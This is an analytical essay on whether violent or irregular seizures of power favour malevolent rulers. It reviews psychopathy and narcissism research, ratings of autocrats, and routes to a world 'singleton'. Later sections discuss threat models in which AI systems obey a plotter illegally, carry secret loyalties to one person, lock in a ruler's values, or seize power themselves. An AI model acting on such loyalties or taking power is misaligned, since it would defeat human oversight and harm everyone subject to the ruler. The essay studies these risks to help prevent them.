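| Narcissistic personality disorder, broad criteria | 43,093 American adults | 6.2% |
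| Narcissistic personality disorder, strict criteria | the same Americans | 1.0% |
| Average answer of at least 4 out of 5 on the dark factor questionnaire | more than 2 million website visitors | about 3% |

Every percentage in the table depends on the cutoff researchers choose. Clinicians who use the Psychopathy Checklist interview a person, read his files and give him 0, 1 or 2 points for each of 20 features. He usually counts as a psychopath if he scores at least 30 out of 40. The psychologist Robert Hare developed the checklist by studying prisoners, and three of the features are juvenile delinquency, revoked parole and a varied criminal record. A callous man the police have never caught can lose six points on those alone. *What is malevolence?* therefore considers the 4.5% figure more relevant than the 1.2% figure to the question of who might gain power.

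But some of the questionnaires behind the higher figure had low cutoffs for psychopathy. Two studies counted students as psychopaths if they scored at least 3 on eight out of 16 statements. Researchers in Belgium instead required a total score more than two standard deviations above the average. If scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of the people used to calculate the average will score that high, so this method largely determines the result in advance. The Spanish study was stricter, requiring a person to show most of the traits that a given theory of psychopathy lists, each at least one standard deviation from the average. Few people are unusual in so many ways at once, and Sanz-García and colleagues got low figures with all six definitions of this kind that they tried.

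A diagnosis of narcissistic personality disorder requires five out of nine symptoms. The share of people who qualified was 6.2% when at least one symptom had to cause problems at work or in social life, and 1.0% when every symptom had to cause distress or impairment. The stricter rule excludes narcissists whose grandiosity has never harmed them, though they may be more likely to gain power than those whose symptoms seriously disrupt their lives.

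The measured rate of psychopathy also depends on who takes part. In the combined studies, the share of psychopaths was 1.9% in community samples, 8.1% among university students and 12.9% in organisations. It was 7.9% among men and 2.9% among women, which is relevant because nearly everyone who has seized a country by force was a man. However, the Spanish study found no significant difference between the sexes.

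For an argument about rulers, the exact base rate matters less than whether leaders score higher than other people on the same test. In the toy model of repeated selection, raising the base rate from 1.2% to 4.5% has the same effect as adding about two rounds in which malevolent contenders are twice as likely to survive. Many popular claims about leaders don't rest on a comparison that uses the same test for both groups.

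### Managers and executives

The figure of 12.9% for organisations gives only weak support to newspaper reports that one in five chief executives is a psychopath. It comes from just three samples, with 668 people in total, and many of them were not leaders. They included 261 purchasing professionals and 204 employees of an advertising agency, nearly half of whom had low-level jobs. The figure is not far below the 15.7% that Hare reported for male prisoners in North America, but the purchasing professionals and agency employees filled in questionnaires, whereas clinicians assessed the prisoners with the checklist.

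The other 203 were American managers and executives, whom Babiak, Neumann and Hare assessed with the checklist for a 2010 study. According to *What is malevolence?*, the psychopaths among them communicated well and thought strategically, and their supervisors sometimes rated them highly. But they were poor at managing people and working in teams, and their subordinates gave them bad reviews. Someone like this could do well in any organisation where superiors decide on promotions.

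It is harder to tell from this study whether managers are more often psychopaths than other people, because there is no good group to compare them with. Of the other samples that Sanz-García and colleagues collected, only one was assessed with the full checklist and the same cut-off. That sample was 224 Canadian men without antisocial personality disorder. Because that diagnosis overlaps with psychopathy, almost any group would look psychopathic next to them.

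*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) looked at how psychopathy scores correlate with leadership, so it didn't need a cut-off for who counts as a psychopath. Across 92 samples, people with higher scores were slightly more likely to become leaders and performed slightly worse as leaders. Credé told Iowa State University (2018) that there was "simply no evidence" that psychopaths staff every executive suite.

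Psychologists usually call a correlation weak if it is around 0.1 or less. If half the people in a group become leaders, a correlation of 0.1 between psychopathy and leadership would mean that about 55% of people with above-average psychopathy scores become leaders, compared with 45% of the rest. Some ordinary traits predict leadership much better. *Personality and leadership* (2002), which combined 73 samples, gives a correlation of 0.31 for extraversion and 0.28 for conscientiousness. At 0.31, about two-thirds of the more extraverted half would become leaders, compared with about one-third of the less extraverted half.

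The result for psychopathy also depends on what counts as becoming a leader. *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad* reports that psychopathy correlated with the number of leadership positions people had held, but not with their peers' ratings of who led informally. This fits the idea that such managers impress their superiors more than their colleagues. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Landay and Harms wrote that men with psychopathic tendencies were more likely to become leaders, while women with them were less likely to be rated as effective. An average over both sexes may therefore understate the advantage for men. Landay and Harms also suggested that moderate levels might be best for performance, because very bold people act when others hesitate, but very reckless and nasty people frighten their staff.

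Even a weak correlation between dangerous traits and success in gaining power can matter in the highest positions. Suppose both follow bell curves, they correlate at 0.1, and 3% of people have dangerously high levels of the traits. Among the most successful 1% of people, about 5% would then have such levels, and among the most successful one in a million, about 8%. If the correlation were 0.3, the share among the one in a million would be about a third. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows whether a correlation found among ordinary managers holds at such extremes. But they show that Landay and her colleagues' result is compatible with a limited excess of dangerous people in the highest positions.

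*Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2014) combined earlier studies and found that narcissists were also more likely to become leaders, but on average were neither better nor worse at leading. It attributes their advantage to extraversion, since narcissists tend to be outgoing and groups tend to choose outgoing people. A group that wants a lively leader may therefore choose a narcissist unintentionally. This advantage might disappear in a military conspiracy, where a talkative member endangers everyone involved.

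Dark traits don't generally seem to help people do their jobs. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) analysed 245 samples with 43,907 people and found that those higher in Machiavellianism and psychopathy performed worse. Something other than power may also attract people with psychopathic traits to certain careers. *Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life* (Lilienfeld, Latzman and colleagues, 2014), an online survey of 3,388 people, found higher levels of these traits among managers, but also among people in dangerous jobs, such as firefighters and miners. Most of the associations in the survey were small.

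Business is a limited test of the view that lawless contests favour the ruthless, because managers compete under the law. If that view is right, weak correlations are to be expected in a lawful setting, but they are also consistent with many other views.

### Elected politicians

Politicians seldom answer personality questionnaires, and when they do, the results conflict. *What is malevolence?* compares candidates for German state parliaments with German students. The candidates scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher on D, a considerable gap on a scale from 1 to 5. The true gap may be larger, since candidates had good reasons to hide dark traits. But they answered only six questions, and students are a poor substitute for the general public. In Denmark, politicians rated themselves higher than voters did on honesty and humility. They may be more honest than their voters, or they may be better at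 presenting themselves.

Experts tend to rate American presidents as more narcissistic than the general population. Watts and colleagues reported in 2013 that presidents rated higher in grandiose narcissism also had stronger reputations for greatness. Presidents rated high in grandiose narcissism or psychopathy were more likely to tolerate unethical behaviour by their subordinates. But the raters knew how each presidency had turned out, which may have influenced their ratings. A study of presidents alone also can't show whether narcissism helped them win, because that would require ratings of the candidates they beat.

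Nai and Toros (2020), in *The peculiar personality of strongmen*, made the largest comparison that bears directly on autocrats. They used ratings of 157 leading candidates in 81 elections worldwide between June 2016 and July 2019. More than 1,800 scholars contributed, an average of 6.3 per candidate. For each dark trait, the scholars answered two questions on a scale from 0 to 4, such as whether the candidate "tends to be callous or insensitive". Nai and Toros picked out 14 successful right-wing politicians whom observers often describe as autocrats, including Vladimir Putin, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Viktor Orbán, Rodrigo Duterte and Donald Trump.

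The autocrats scored higher on all three traits. Nai and Toros express each gap as d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. They used a shortcut that assumes groups of equal size, which understates the gap here because one group has 14 members and the other 143. The figures in brackets come from applying the formula for unequal groups to the same test results.

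| Trait | Average of 14 autocrats | Average of 143 others | d, autocrats and all others | d, autocrats and 59 right-wing others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 3.05 | 2.15 | 0.67 (1.2) | 0.60 (0.75) |
| Narcissism | 3.39 | 2.77 | 0.58 (1.0) | 0.59 (0.73) |
| Machiavellianism | 2.83 | 2.18 | 0.51 (0.9) | 0.46 (0.58) |

These differences are large compared with any found in business. With a d of 1.2, a randomly chosen autocrat would have a higher psychopathy rating than a randomly chosen other leader about 80% of the time. The comparison with right-wing leaders is fairer, because the raters leaned slightly left (averaging 4.39 on a ten-point scale) and all 14 autocrats were on the right. In that comparison, the chance falls to about 70%. With so few autocrats, the true d for psychopathy could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3, and the difference in Machiavellianism narrowly missed statistical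 significance.

Comparing autocrats only with right-wing leaders removes the effect of a general dislike of the right, but not of a particular dislike of autocrats. Nai and Toros refer to earlier work in which experts and students gave similar ratings that often matched newspaper descriptions. This shows that people agree about the leaders' public image, but not that the image is accurate, since scholars and students read the same newspapers. In later work, Nai used a statistical correction, which he described to Krzyżanowska, in *Some Like it Dark*. He estimated how far raters' own politics predicted their ratings and kept only what was left over. This removes the difference if left-wing experts rate a conservative one point darker than right-wing experts do, but it doesn't correct errors that experts of all persuasions share, such as overestimating the callousness of a leader who insults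 journalists.

The comparison is also partly circular. Nai and Toros chose their autocrats by reputation, and a reputation for bullying opponents probably raised both a candidate's chance of being on the list and their psychopathy score, even though the raters weren't asked whether the candidate was an autocrat. The ratings of six of the eight personality traits also tended to move together. A single dimension, with agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability at one end and the three dark traits at the other, accounted for 53% of the variation. Extraversion and openness formed a separate dimension. Real personalities may be organised like this, or the raters may have mostly recorded how much they disapproved of someone.

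Several of the autocrats had already governed for years when the scholars rated them, so power may have changed them. Nai and Toros also selected successful autocrats, while many of the other candidates had lost. They did not count Marine Le Pen or Geert Wilders as autocrats, because neither had gained national power. If the comparison group included such people, the study would understate the difference between autocrats and other candidates.

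Nai's 2024 book with Jürgen Maier, *Dark Politics*, covers more leaders than his earlier work, with data on more than 200 politicians in over 80 countries. He told Krzyżanowska that dark traits were much more closely related to populism than to being on the left or the right. Voters on average dislike a dark personality, so it is a risky asset for a candidate, though he thought it seemed to help incumbents. In the year after countries elected darker leaders, their economies did slightly better and their scores for political rights fell slightly. Countries that already had such leaders when the Covid pandemic began had higher death rates in its first six months. Nai calls these findings preliminary.

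A further study by Nai and his colleagues, which the University of Amsterdam announced in 2025, compared more than 90 politicians in 40 elections. Supporters of politicians with dark traits were more hostile to the other side, while the opposing politicians' traits made little or no difference to this hostility. Leaders with dark traits may make their followers more hostile, but voters who are already hostile may also be more likely to choose such leaders. If they are, periods of conflict would bring more people with dark traits to power, even through free elections.

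### People who took power by force

Every leader in Nai's studies had stood in an election. All 14 autocrats in the 2020 study came to power by winning elections, and the study excluded countries without competitive elections, such as China and North Korea. A candidate has to appeal to millions of voters, whereas a coup leader has to persuade a few dozen armed people to risk their lives and keep a secret. Traits that help with one may not help with the other, so it would be a mistake to apply an estimate from elected autocrats to people who seize power.

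Most of the evidence on people who seized power comes from biographies and from psychologists who diagnose leaders they have never met. Several writers see malignant narcissism in dictators. It combines narcissistic personality disorder, antisocial behaviour, paranoia, and sadism that the person accepts as part of himself. Dictators seem to fit this description partly because the diagnosis restates what they did, since a ruler who has had thousands of people shot shows antisocial behaviour by definition. Some of a dictator's suspicion may also be reasonable, because people do plot against dictators. Another symptom, a preoccupation with fantasies of unlimited power, is hard to apply to a ruler like Stalin, who had nearly unlimited power in reality.

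Applying the Psychopathy Checklist to revolutionaries has a similar problem. Stalin was repeatedly arrested as a young man and escaped from exile several times. A clinician who didn't know the circumstances might count this as a criminal record and a failure to obey the terms of his release. Many people who opposed the tsar and never hurt anyone could be scored the same way.

Writers also choose which dictators to diagnose. There are many psychological portraits of Hitler, Stalin and Saddam Hussein, and hardly any of colonels who took over a small country, governed it uneventfully for four years and retired. The famous cases show that extremely malevolent people can seize power, but not how often this happens, because nobody has calculated what share of all those who took power by force were extremely malevolent.

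Hindsight makes the problem worse, because biographers look harder for early signs of cruelty in someone who became a mass murderer. Suppose that half of all coup leaders were bullies at school, whether or not they later became mass murderers. If biographers uncover the bullying for 90% of the bullies who became mass murderers but only a third of the others, the published record will show bullying in 45% of the murderers and 17% of the rest, purely because biographers looked harder at the murderers.

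Knowing the outcome also changes how people interpret undisputed facts. When Trotsky put down the Kronstadt revolt, he could be seen as a commander defending a threatened government. If he had defeated Stalin and then carried out his own purges, historians would probably treat Kronstadt as an early sign of psychopathy. But dictators also destroy embarrassing documents, frighten witnesses and commission flattering biographies, so some may have been worse than the surviving evidence suggests.

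The most useful evidence about rulers' characters was written down before their worst crimes. In 1923, years before the purges of the 1930s, Lenin warned that Stalin was too rude to be general secretary, though his warning was mild compared with what followed. Churchill and Truman formed favourable impressions of Stalin even after the purges, which shows how unreliable personal judgements can be. Early evidence like Lenin's warning makes it plausible that Stalin's character was already unusual when he rose to power, but it is little help in estimating how many of the world's successful coup leaders were like him.

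### A study that could settle the question

A better study would start with a list of attempts to take power by force, including failed ones. For each attempt, researchers would compare the leader with people of similar age and rank who could have tried but didn't, such as other colonels in the same army. They would also include people who came to office legally in the same country around the same time. Classifying the routes to power is feasible, since Jones and Olken have already separated autocrats who seized power from other autocrats in their work on economic growth, but measuring personality would be harder.

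To avoid hindsight bias, the researchers would use only documents written before the attempt, such as letters, school reports, military assessments and court records. They would remove names, places and anything else that might reveal who the person was. Several trained readers, who didn't know whether he had succeeded or what he did afterwards, would then score each file for specific conduct, such as betraying a friend for a small advantage or hurting someone when there was nothing to gain. Some people would still be recognizable. Most historians would identify Stalin, for example, from a file about a former student priest who robbed banks for a revolutionary party. Each reader would therefore also guess the person's identity, and the researchers would discard the scores of anyone who guessed correctly.

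Researchers would first need to test the method on living people. Volunteers could take the questionnaire for D, let their acquaintances rate them, and supply old letters and school reports. If trained readers can't tell from these documents who scores high, there is no reason to trust their scores for dead colonels. The test would also show how much the readers miss when an intelligent person has hidden his character.

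If 3% of ordinary officers and 6% of coup leaders were malevolent, researchers would need about 750 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They probably couldn't find that many well-documented coup leaders. If they compared average malevolence scores instead, and the true difference were half a standard deviation, about 64 people in each group would be enough. But they would learn less about the rare extreme cases, which may matter most.

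If coup leaders scored higher on dark traits than their fellow officers, researchers would need to study failed coups to tell whether the traits only made people try to seize power or also helped them succeed. The first explanation would fit if successful leaders scored no higher than failed ones, while higher scores among successful leaders would suggest the second. The best comparisons would involve coups that succeeded or failed largely by luck, for instance because a plane landed late. Successful and failed leaders should have similar traits in those cases, so a large difference would suggest that the readers had guessed the outcome or that the winners' files had survived in a different state. Researchers could then follow the successful leaders to see whether those whose files showed more dark traits killed more people in power.

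## How the route to a singleton shapes the values it ends up with

A singleton could come from something like a coup, a war, emergency powers that a leader never gave back, or a treaty. Each route favours different people and leaves a different number of people able to refuse the winner. Even if coup leaders turned out to be much more ruthless than their fellow officers, this would matter only if something like a coup produced the singleton.

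The economist Bryan Caplan argued in an Econlib blog post, *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism*, that revolutions produce the worst dictators because they select for bloodthirsty, risk-taking true believers. He thought an established dictatorship attracts opportunists who are more cautious, and that heredity selects least for a hunger for power. Caplan offered no data and was comparing routes to power within a single country, but the same reasoning can be applied to the whole world.

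### Four routes compared

The last column of the table is a judgement, since nobody has measured how strongly any of these routes selects for ruthlessness.

| Route | Who competes | Who can veto | Helpers the winner needs | Selection for ruthlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military conquest | Leaders of the strongest states | Generals, soldiers, parliaments, enemy armies | Until now, millions | Fairly strong |
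| Coup in a leading state or company | Officers, ministers, executives | Other commanders, soldiers, officials, employees | Dozens to begin, thousands to keep control | Strong |
| Emergency powers never returned | People already in office | Parliament, courts, the army | A small circle, plus officials who obey because the orders look legal | Moderate |
| Union by treaty | Governments, and later the candidates for office | Every state that could refuse to join | Most of the world's governments | Weak at the founding |

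In a war for world supremacy, the state with the most people, industry and technology will probably win, whatever its leader is like. The winning leader's character then depends mostly on how his country chose him. But he also has to be willing to fight such a war. From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it didn't use them to subdue the Soviet Union. If several states in turn get a chance to conquer the world, the first to succeed will be one whose leader was willing to try. This would favour ruthless leaders even if every country picked its leader by lottery.

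According to *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, almost no state has openly tried to take over large territories in the past fifty years, though Russia's invasion of Ukraine makes this less reassuring. A country with a large enough lead in technology might conquer others without fighting, because the threat of attack could make them give in. It would then need fewer soldiers, and they would have fewer occasions to mutiny.

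A coup plotter takes over an army and an economy that other people built. 80,000 Hours thinks that control of a great power may be the most likely way for a totalitarian regime to shape the long-term future, even if it never conquers the rest of the world. A coup plotter can bypass voters but still needs soldiers to cooperate. In August 1991, opponents of Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms detained him and sent tanks into Moscow. The special forces they were relying on would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. The head of a company would also have to take over his own government or become stronger than it, because it has an army and he doesn't.

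Emergency powers begin legally, so the people who compete for them have usually risen through ordinary politics. In March 1933 the German parliament allowed Hitler's government to make laws without it for four years. The law needed a two-thirds majority, and it passed with the Communist deputies under arrest or in hiding and stormtroopers in the chamber. Only the Social Democrats voted against it. The regime extended the law whenever it was due to expire. Winston Churchill's government also had sweeping powers during the Second World War, but he left office when he lost the election of 1945. Most of the selection on this route therefore happens at the end of the emergency, when leaders who respect the law give their powers back and others keep them. In a discussion on Econlib (2005), one reader suggested that future dictators may cause much of the disorder that makes people willing to give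 up their freedom.

A treaty gives a single person much less influence, because every government can refuse to sign. But a world union would need someone to run it, and that would be the political office most worth winning. Two other readers in the same discussion disagreed about how safe a world union would be. Herb Kahler wanted a planned world constitution with balanced powers, and argued that a would-be despot would have no foreign enemy to use as an excuse and no large army to win over. A reader called James replied that many countries have constitutions their governments ignore, and that officials would ignore one even more readily if their subjects had nowhere else to go.

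Kahler's point about foreign enemies is good, but rulers can also invent enemies at home, as Stalin did with the kulaks. James's objection becomes more serious over time. If a democratic world union has a 1% chance of falling to a dictator each decade, the chance that it falls at least once in 500 years is about 40%. One dictatorship may not matter much in the long run if the union can recover from it, but if a dictator can make his rule permanent, the union has to avoid dictatorship in every decade.

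Caplan has a similar worry about world government. He thinks people who turn to it for protection against other global catastrophes could be preparing the way for totalitarianism, which he considers the greater threat. In a passage that Econlib (2008) reprinted, he gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand, though he admitted that this involved guesswork.

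The leaders already in power also affect which route the world takes. Althaus and Baumann expect malevolent leaders to make war between great powers more likely and to prefer threats to peaceful bargaining. Such leaders would make conquest more likely and a treaty less likely, though Althaus and Baumann consider the evidence for these effects fairly weak.

### When a ruler no longer needs soldiers

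A dictator needs soldiers to arrest his opponents, clerks to pay the soldiers, and engineers to keep the power stations running. Any of them can refuse, resign or warn the intended victims. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that this need for cooperation has restrained people who wanted to seize power, and that AI systems capable of doing the work of soldiers and officials could remove that restraint.

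Some invented numbers illustrate how much the restraint might matter. Suppose each person a plotter asks for help has a 2% chance of giving him away. With 10 helpers, he has an 82% chance of keeping his secret. The chance falls to 13% with 100 helpers and practically zero with 1,000. Real soldiers and officials don't decide independently, as this calculation assumes. Many will go along with a coup if they expect everyone else to, so large conspiracies do better than these numbers suggest. But a plotter who could replace 90 of his 100 helpers with machines would still be much safer.

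The machines would have to obey him even when he broke the law. *Here Are The Pathways*, a later discussion of the same danger, mentions both overt and secret loyalties. An AI system with an overt loyalty openly takes orders from one person, such as a president. A leader with emergency powers might demand this in the name of national security. An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve everybody but secretly aims to help one person, which would suit someone who has no legal claim to rule.

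Replacing people with machines would also change who wins. At present, a plotter who frightens everyone he meets has trouble finding accomplices. If he needed hardly any, some people who are now too obviously malevolent to seize power might manage it. Someone less ruthless could succeed too, because a person without allies doesn't have to betray any. Being one of the few people who control the most capable systems would matter most. The final step might then select less strongly for ruthlessness than a civil war does, and the winner's character would depend more on how those few people had reached their positions.

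The winner would also owe very little to anyone. In selectorate theory, dictators must reward a small winning coalition to stay in power. If machines did all the essential work, the winner wouldn't need even that coalition, so he could spend the world's resources as he liked. His character would therefore matter more than that of any past dictator, even if the contest had done little to select for it.

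*Here Are The Pathways* calls the argument convincing but new, with little empirical work behind it. Nobody has taken over a country in this way. Well-designed AI systems might refuse an illegal order more reliably than frightened conscripts do.

### How a malevolent person could come to control advanced AI

Jim Buhler (2023), in *Breakdowns of conditions for malevolence to cause an AGI-related long-term catastrophe*, started from the disaster and worked backwards to the conditions for it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. Buhler considers people who value punishment, conflict, destruction, death or harm for its own sake. This excludes people whose goals are merely strange, such as making as many paperclips as possible, though pursuing such a goal could also end in catastrophe.

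Buhler sees several ways for a malevolent person to shape AGI once humanity has developed it. They could run a project that builds one, provided that no rival system immediately overpowers it. They could hold a decisive job in someone else's project or a political office with power over it, or they could take control without permission. Someone whose aims are only somewhat malevolent could also cause a worse outcome than they intended, if the AI learned their values incorrectly or acted on what it predicted they would want after further reflection.

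Buhler's list shows that a malevolent person could gain this kind of influence without winning a violent struggle, though he gives no probabilities for comparing the cases. Someone with a decisive job in an AI project may have been promoted simply for being good at his work, and the research on managers suggests that psychopathic traits give people only a slight advantage in winning promotion. A person who takes control without permission is more like a coup leader, because he has already shown that he will break rules to gain power. The case of the somewhat malevolent person is the most speculative, because it depends on how future AI systems interpret people's wishes. It is still worrying, because vengeful people are far more common than people like Stalin.

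To form a singleton, someone who controls one powerful AI system would still have to defeat or absorb every other state and every comparable system. The more evenly matched the contenders are, the harder this would be, and the more likely that person would be to need a bargain with some of the others.

### How one person's wishes become lasting policy

A ruler's cruel order becomes lasting policy only if nobody can reverse it, either while he rules or after his death. Past totalitarian regimes ended or softened because foreigners defeated them, their own people resisted, or their values changed over time, often after a leader died.

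Foreign countries can weaken a dictatorship even in peacetime. A regime that wanted to last would raise its future leaders in isolation, so that they never doubted its doctrine. But it would also have to keep up with other countries' technology, and its future leaders can't learn about that technology without seeing how people live elsewhere. In extracts from his work on Econlib, Caplan argued that such contact demoralises them. A world government would have no other countries to keep up with, so it would lose much less by keeping its future leaders ignorant. One reader suggested ancient Egypt as an example of how long a state can last without outside pressure to change. The comparison is loose, since Egypt went through civil wars, foreign conquests and about thirty dynasties.

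The loss of foreign rivals also weakens domestic opponents. A general who turns against a world ruler can't flee abroad or ask a foreign government for weapons. If machines have replaced his soldiers, he can't mutiny either. A ruler who took power with such machines would not need soldiers' cooperation from the start, while one who came to office by treaty might need years to reach that point.

His aims would determine how he used this freedom. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), Caplan argues that the totalitarian governments of Russia, Germany and China needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power. Most of it served to turn ordinary people, with their own selfish concerns, into willing servants of their rulers. People resist such a change, so the rulers had to threaten them and carry out the threats on a massive scale. Some victims, such as aristocrats persecuted for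 their birth, couldn't have obeyed even if they had wanted to.

If Caplan is right, a ruler with no rivals would lose only a small part of the motive for terror. It is hard to tell how small, because a massacre meant to remake society also frightens potential rebels. A ruler with very advanced technology might be able to change people without hurting them, which would be a different kind of disaster. He might also finish remaking society, and he would then have less reason to use force because the new generation would never have known anything else.

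So far, no totalitarian ruler has solved the problem of succession. Milder rulers followed both Stalin and Mao, and Caplan asks whether this was inevitable or just luck. A participant in his online book club suggested it might be inevitable because the most ruthless person wins the first struggle for power and then gets rid of everyone nearly as ruthless, leaving only milder people to succeed him. Caplan agreed that later dictators are usually a big improvement. He thought that after about two generations the cautious opportunists in such a regime vastly outnumber the true believers.

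Caplan's account conflicts with Hayek's view that a totalitarian state keeps promoting people who are ready to do bad things. Khrushchev and Gorbachev fit Caplan's account better. North Korea is a harder case. One book club participant thought that a ruling family could choose an heir as brutal as the founder, but another replied that the children of extreme people tend to be less extreme than their parents. A family also has fewer candidates to choose from than a party does.

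Technology could end succession. Medicine might keep a ruler alive indefinitely. 80,000 Hours also describes a dictator who puts an AI system in control of the army and the police and instructs it to pursue his aims after his death. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the fullest argument that such an arrangement could work.

Finnveden and his co-authors use the Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten as an example of how past rulers failed to make their values last. He ended the worship of every god except Aten and built monuments with names such as "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After he died, people gradually returned to the old religion and demolished many of the monuments. His successors didn't share his beliefs, and he had no way to ensure that they would.

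An AI system's goals could be much more durable, because computers can copy data exactly and repair damage to it. One method is to keep three copies and go by the majority wherever they differ. If each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error at a given place, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least two copies are wrong there is about 3 in a million. Keeping more copies reduces that chance further.

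This keeps the text of the goals the same, but not necessarily their meaning. A system ordered to protect "the nation" forever would have to decide who belongs to the nation after people have settled other planets or redesigned their own bodies. Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, partly because of lock-in. But in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"*, he called lock-in one of the weakest points in his case and his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

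The philosopher William MacAskill, whom Althaus and Baumann quote, points out that an ideology only has to survive until lock-in becomes possible to have permanent effects. The values of whoever rules at that time would therefore matter most. If the Soviet Union had ruled the world, Stalin could have locked in his wishes if the technology to do so had arrived in 1938, while Khrushchev would have had the choice if it had arrived in 1960.

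### What could dilute one person's values

A ruler who seizes power with AI systems has to trust them, because he will have few people left to control them. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* thought this would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves. The ruler's cruelty would then have no lasting effect, but the AI systems' own aims might be no better for everyone else. The commenter also pointed out that if the AI systems did hand power to the ruler, this would be evidence that they were following human instructions.

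A ruler's character would shape only part of what an obedient system did. Even if he gave one order a minute for 16 hours a day, he would give only about 350,000 orders a year, in a world of more than 8 billion people. Officials or machines would have to decide everything else by following existing laws or guessing what he wanted. But if he made a general rule, such as that all heretics must suffer, his machines could apply it to everyone without asking him again.

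He might also have to share power. Suppose five people seize the world together, each independently has a 50% chance of being malevolent, and each keeps a real veto. The chance that all five are malevolent is about 3%, so the group would almost always include someone who might object to cruelty. However, people choose their own accomplices, and a malevolent plotter may avoid anyone with scruples. The vetoes also might not last. Stalin's colleagues lost their power to check him during the 1920s.

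A ruler can also decide not to lock in any values. Good values would then be locked in less often than bad ones, because a modest ruler has reason to leave later generations free to correct his mistakes, while a malevolent one may want to stop them from undoing his wishes. Suppose that 20% of world rulers are malevolent, and that 80% of the malevolent rulers lock in their values but only 20% of the others do. Half of all locked-in singletons would then have malevolent values. Fanatics would be overrepresented in a similar way, since they too want their rules to last forever.

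### A worked example with invented inputs

The chance that a singleton ends in lasting, deliberate cruelty depends on both the route and the ruler. Let s be the share of singletons that come from a power seizure, m the share of those seizers who are malevolent, n the share of other rulers who are malevolent, and c the chance that a malevolent ruler makes cruelty a lasting policy. Then:

chance of lasting cruelty = (s × m + (1 − s) × n) × c

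Every input in this example is invented. Suppose that 40% of singletons form when someone seizes power, that half of the rulers who seize power and 3% of other rulers are malevolent, and that 30% of malevolent rulers make cruelty permanent. Malevolent rulers then control 21.8% of singletons, 20% through seizing power and 1.8% by other routes, and cruelty becomes permanent in about 6.5% of all singletons.

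| Case | s | m | c | Chance of lasting cruelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40% | 50% | 30% | 6.5% |
| Fewer seizures | 10% | 50% | 30% | 2.3% |
| Weak selection | 40% | 7% | 30% | 1.4% |
| Fewer seizures and weak selection | 10% | 7% | 30% | 1.0% |
| Malevolent rulers rarely make cruelty last | 40% | 50% | 3% | 0.7% |
| Malevolent rulers nearly always make cruelty last | 40% | 50% | 90% | 20% |

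The most important input is c. The result is proportional to it, so doubling c doubles the result, while doubling n from 3% to 6% only raises the result from 6.5% to 7.1%. The value of c is also the least known. Historians could try to estimate m by studying people who seized single countries, but they have no similar cases for c, because no ruler has ever controlled the whole world without rivals.

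Preventing seizures of power helps much more if they select strongly for malevolence. Cutting their share from 40% to 10% lowers the result by about 4.2 percentage points in the starting case, but by only about 0.4 points if selection is weak. Preventing them would still matter for other reasons, since a world dictator who isn't malevolent can also do enormous harm.

These percentages apply only if a singleton headed by a person forms. 80,000 Hours roughly estimates the chance of stable totalitarianism over the next century at below 1%, partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist. Multiplying this figure or Caplan's 5% by 6.5% would be a mistake, because both estimates cover only totalitarian governments, while the example also counts singletons with mild rulers and free elections. The example leaves out suffering that an indifferent ruler causes as a by-product, and cruelty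 by fanatics with ordinary personalities.

The inputs may also affect one another. A ruler who seized power has probably removed more vetoes than one who took office under a treaty, so c may be higher for him. If c were 40% for malevolent rulers who seized power and 10% for other malevolent rulers, the result would rise from 6.5% to 8.2%. Making seizures harder might also discourage everyone except the most ruthless. If cutting seizures to 10% of singletons raised the malevolent share of those who seize power from 50% to 80%, the result would be 3.2% instead of 2.3%, still about half the original 6.5%.

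## Can dangerous candidates be identified by screening?

If parties, armies and employers could recognise malevolent people early, fewer of them would get close enough to power to seize it. Althaus and Baumann therefore want psychologists to develop manipulation-proof measures of malevolence, tests that a clever person cannot easily fake. *What is malevolence?* acknowledges that no such test exists yet. The people who most need testing also have the strongest reasons to cheat, and many of them may be good at it.

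### Whom to test

Althaus and Baumann would test heads of government and the chief executives of important companies. They compare this to security clearance for top-secret material, in which officials interview an applicant's former spouses, colleagues and neighbours, read the applicant's medical and psychiatric records, and sometimes give a lie-detector test. Few people would accept this for an ordinary job, but it seems reasonable when the stakes are so high. An honest candidate might even volunteer, to prove to voters that they can trust him.

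The idea of screening leaders is older than their proposal. In *Psychopathy screening for public leadership*, Boddy (2016) used historical and corporate examples to argue that psychopathic leaders make a good first impression and then do disastrous damage. He wanted to reopen a debate that he admitted divided psychopathy researchers. An article on Medical Xpress (2021) called for similar screening in politics, arguing that power attracts callous people while empathic people tend not to want it. Such proposals are unusual. The researcher Clare Diane quotes a review of misconduct in organisations which found that all the well-studied ways of preventing it, such as audits and internal controls, apply to organisations rather than individuals.

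Althaus and Baumann add two groups whose screening would matter only if technology advances much further. The first is the people whose feedback would train powerful AI systems under some plans for making those systems safe, whether that is one person or something like a jury or parliament. If thousands of people each gave a little feedback, one sadist would make hardly any difference, so screening is most useful where a few people's judgements count for a great deal. The second is the first people whose brains are scanned and run as copies on a computer. Such copies might outcompete biological people, and a single malevolent volunteer could become the model for a large part of a new population. Althaus and Baumann concede that screening the first volunteers wouldn't guarantee anything about later copies, since competition might favour malevolence again.

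### How experienced politicians misjudged dictators

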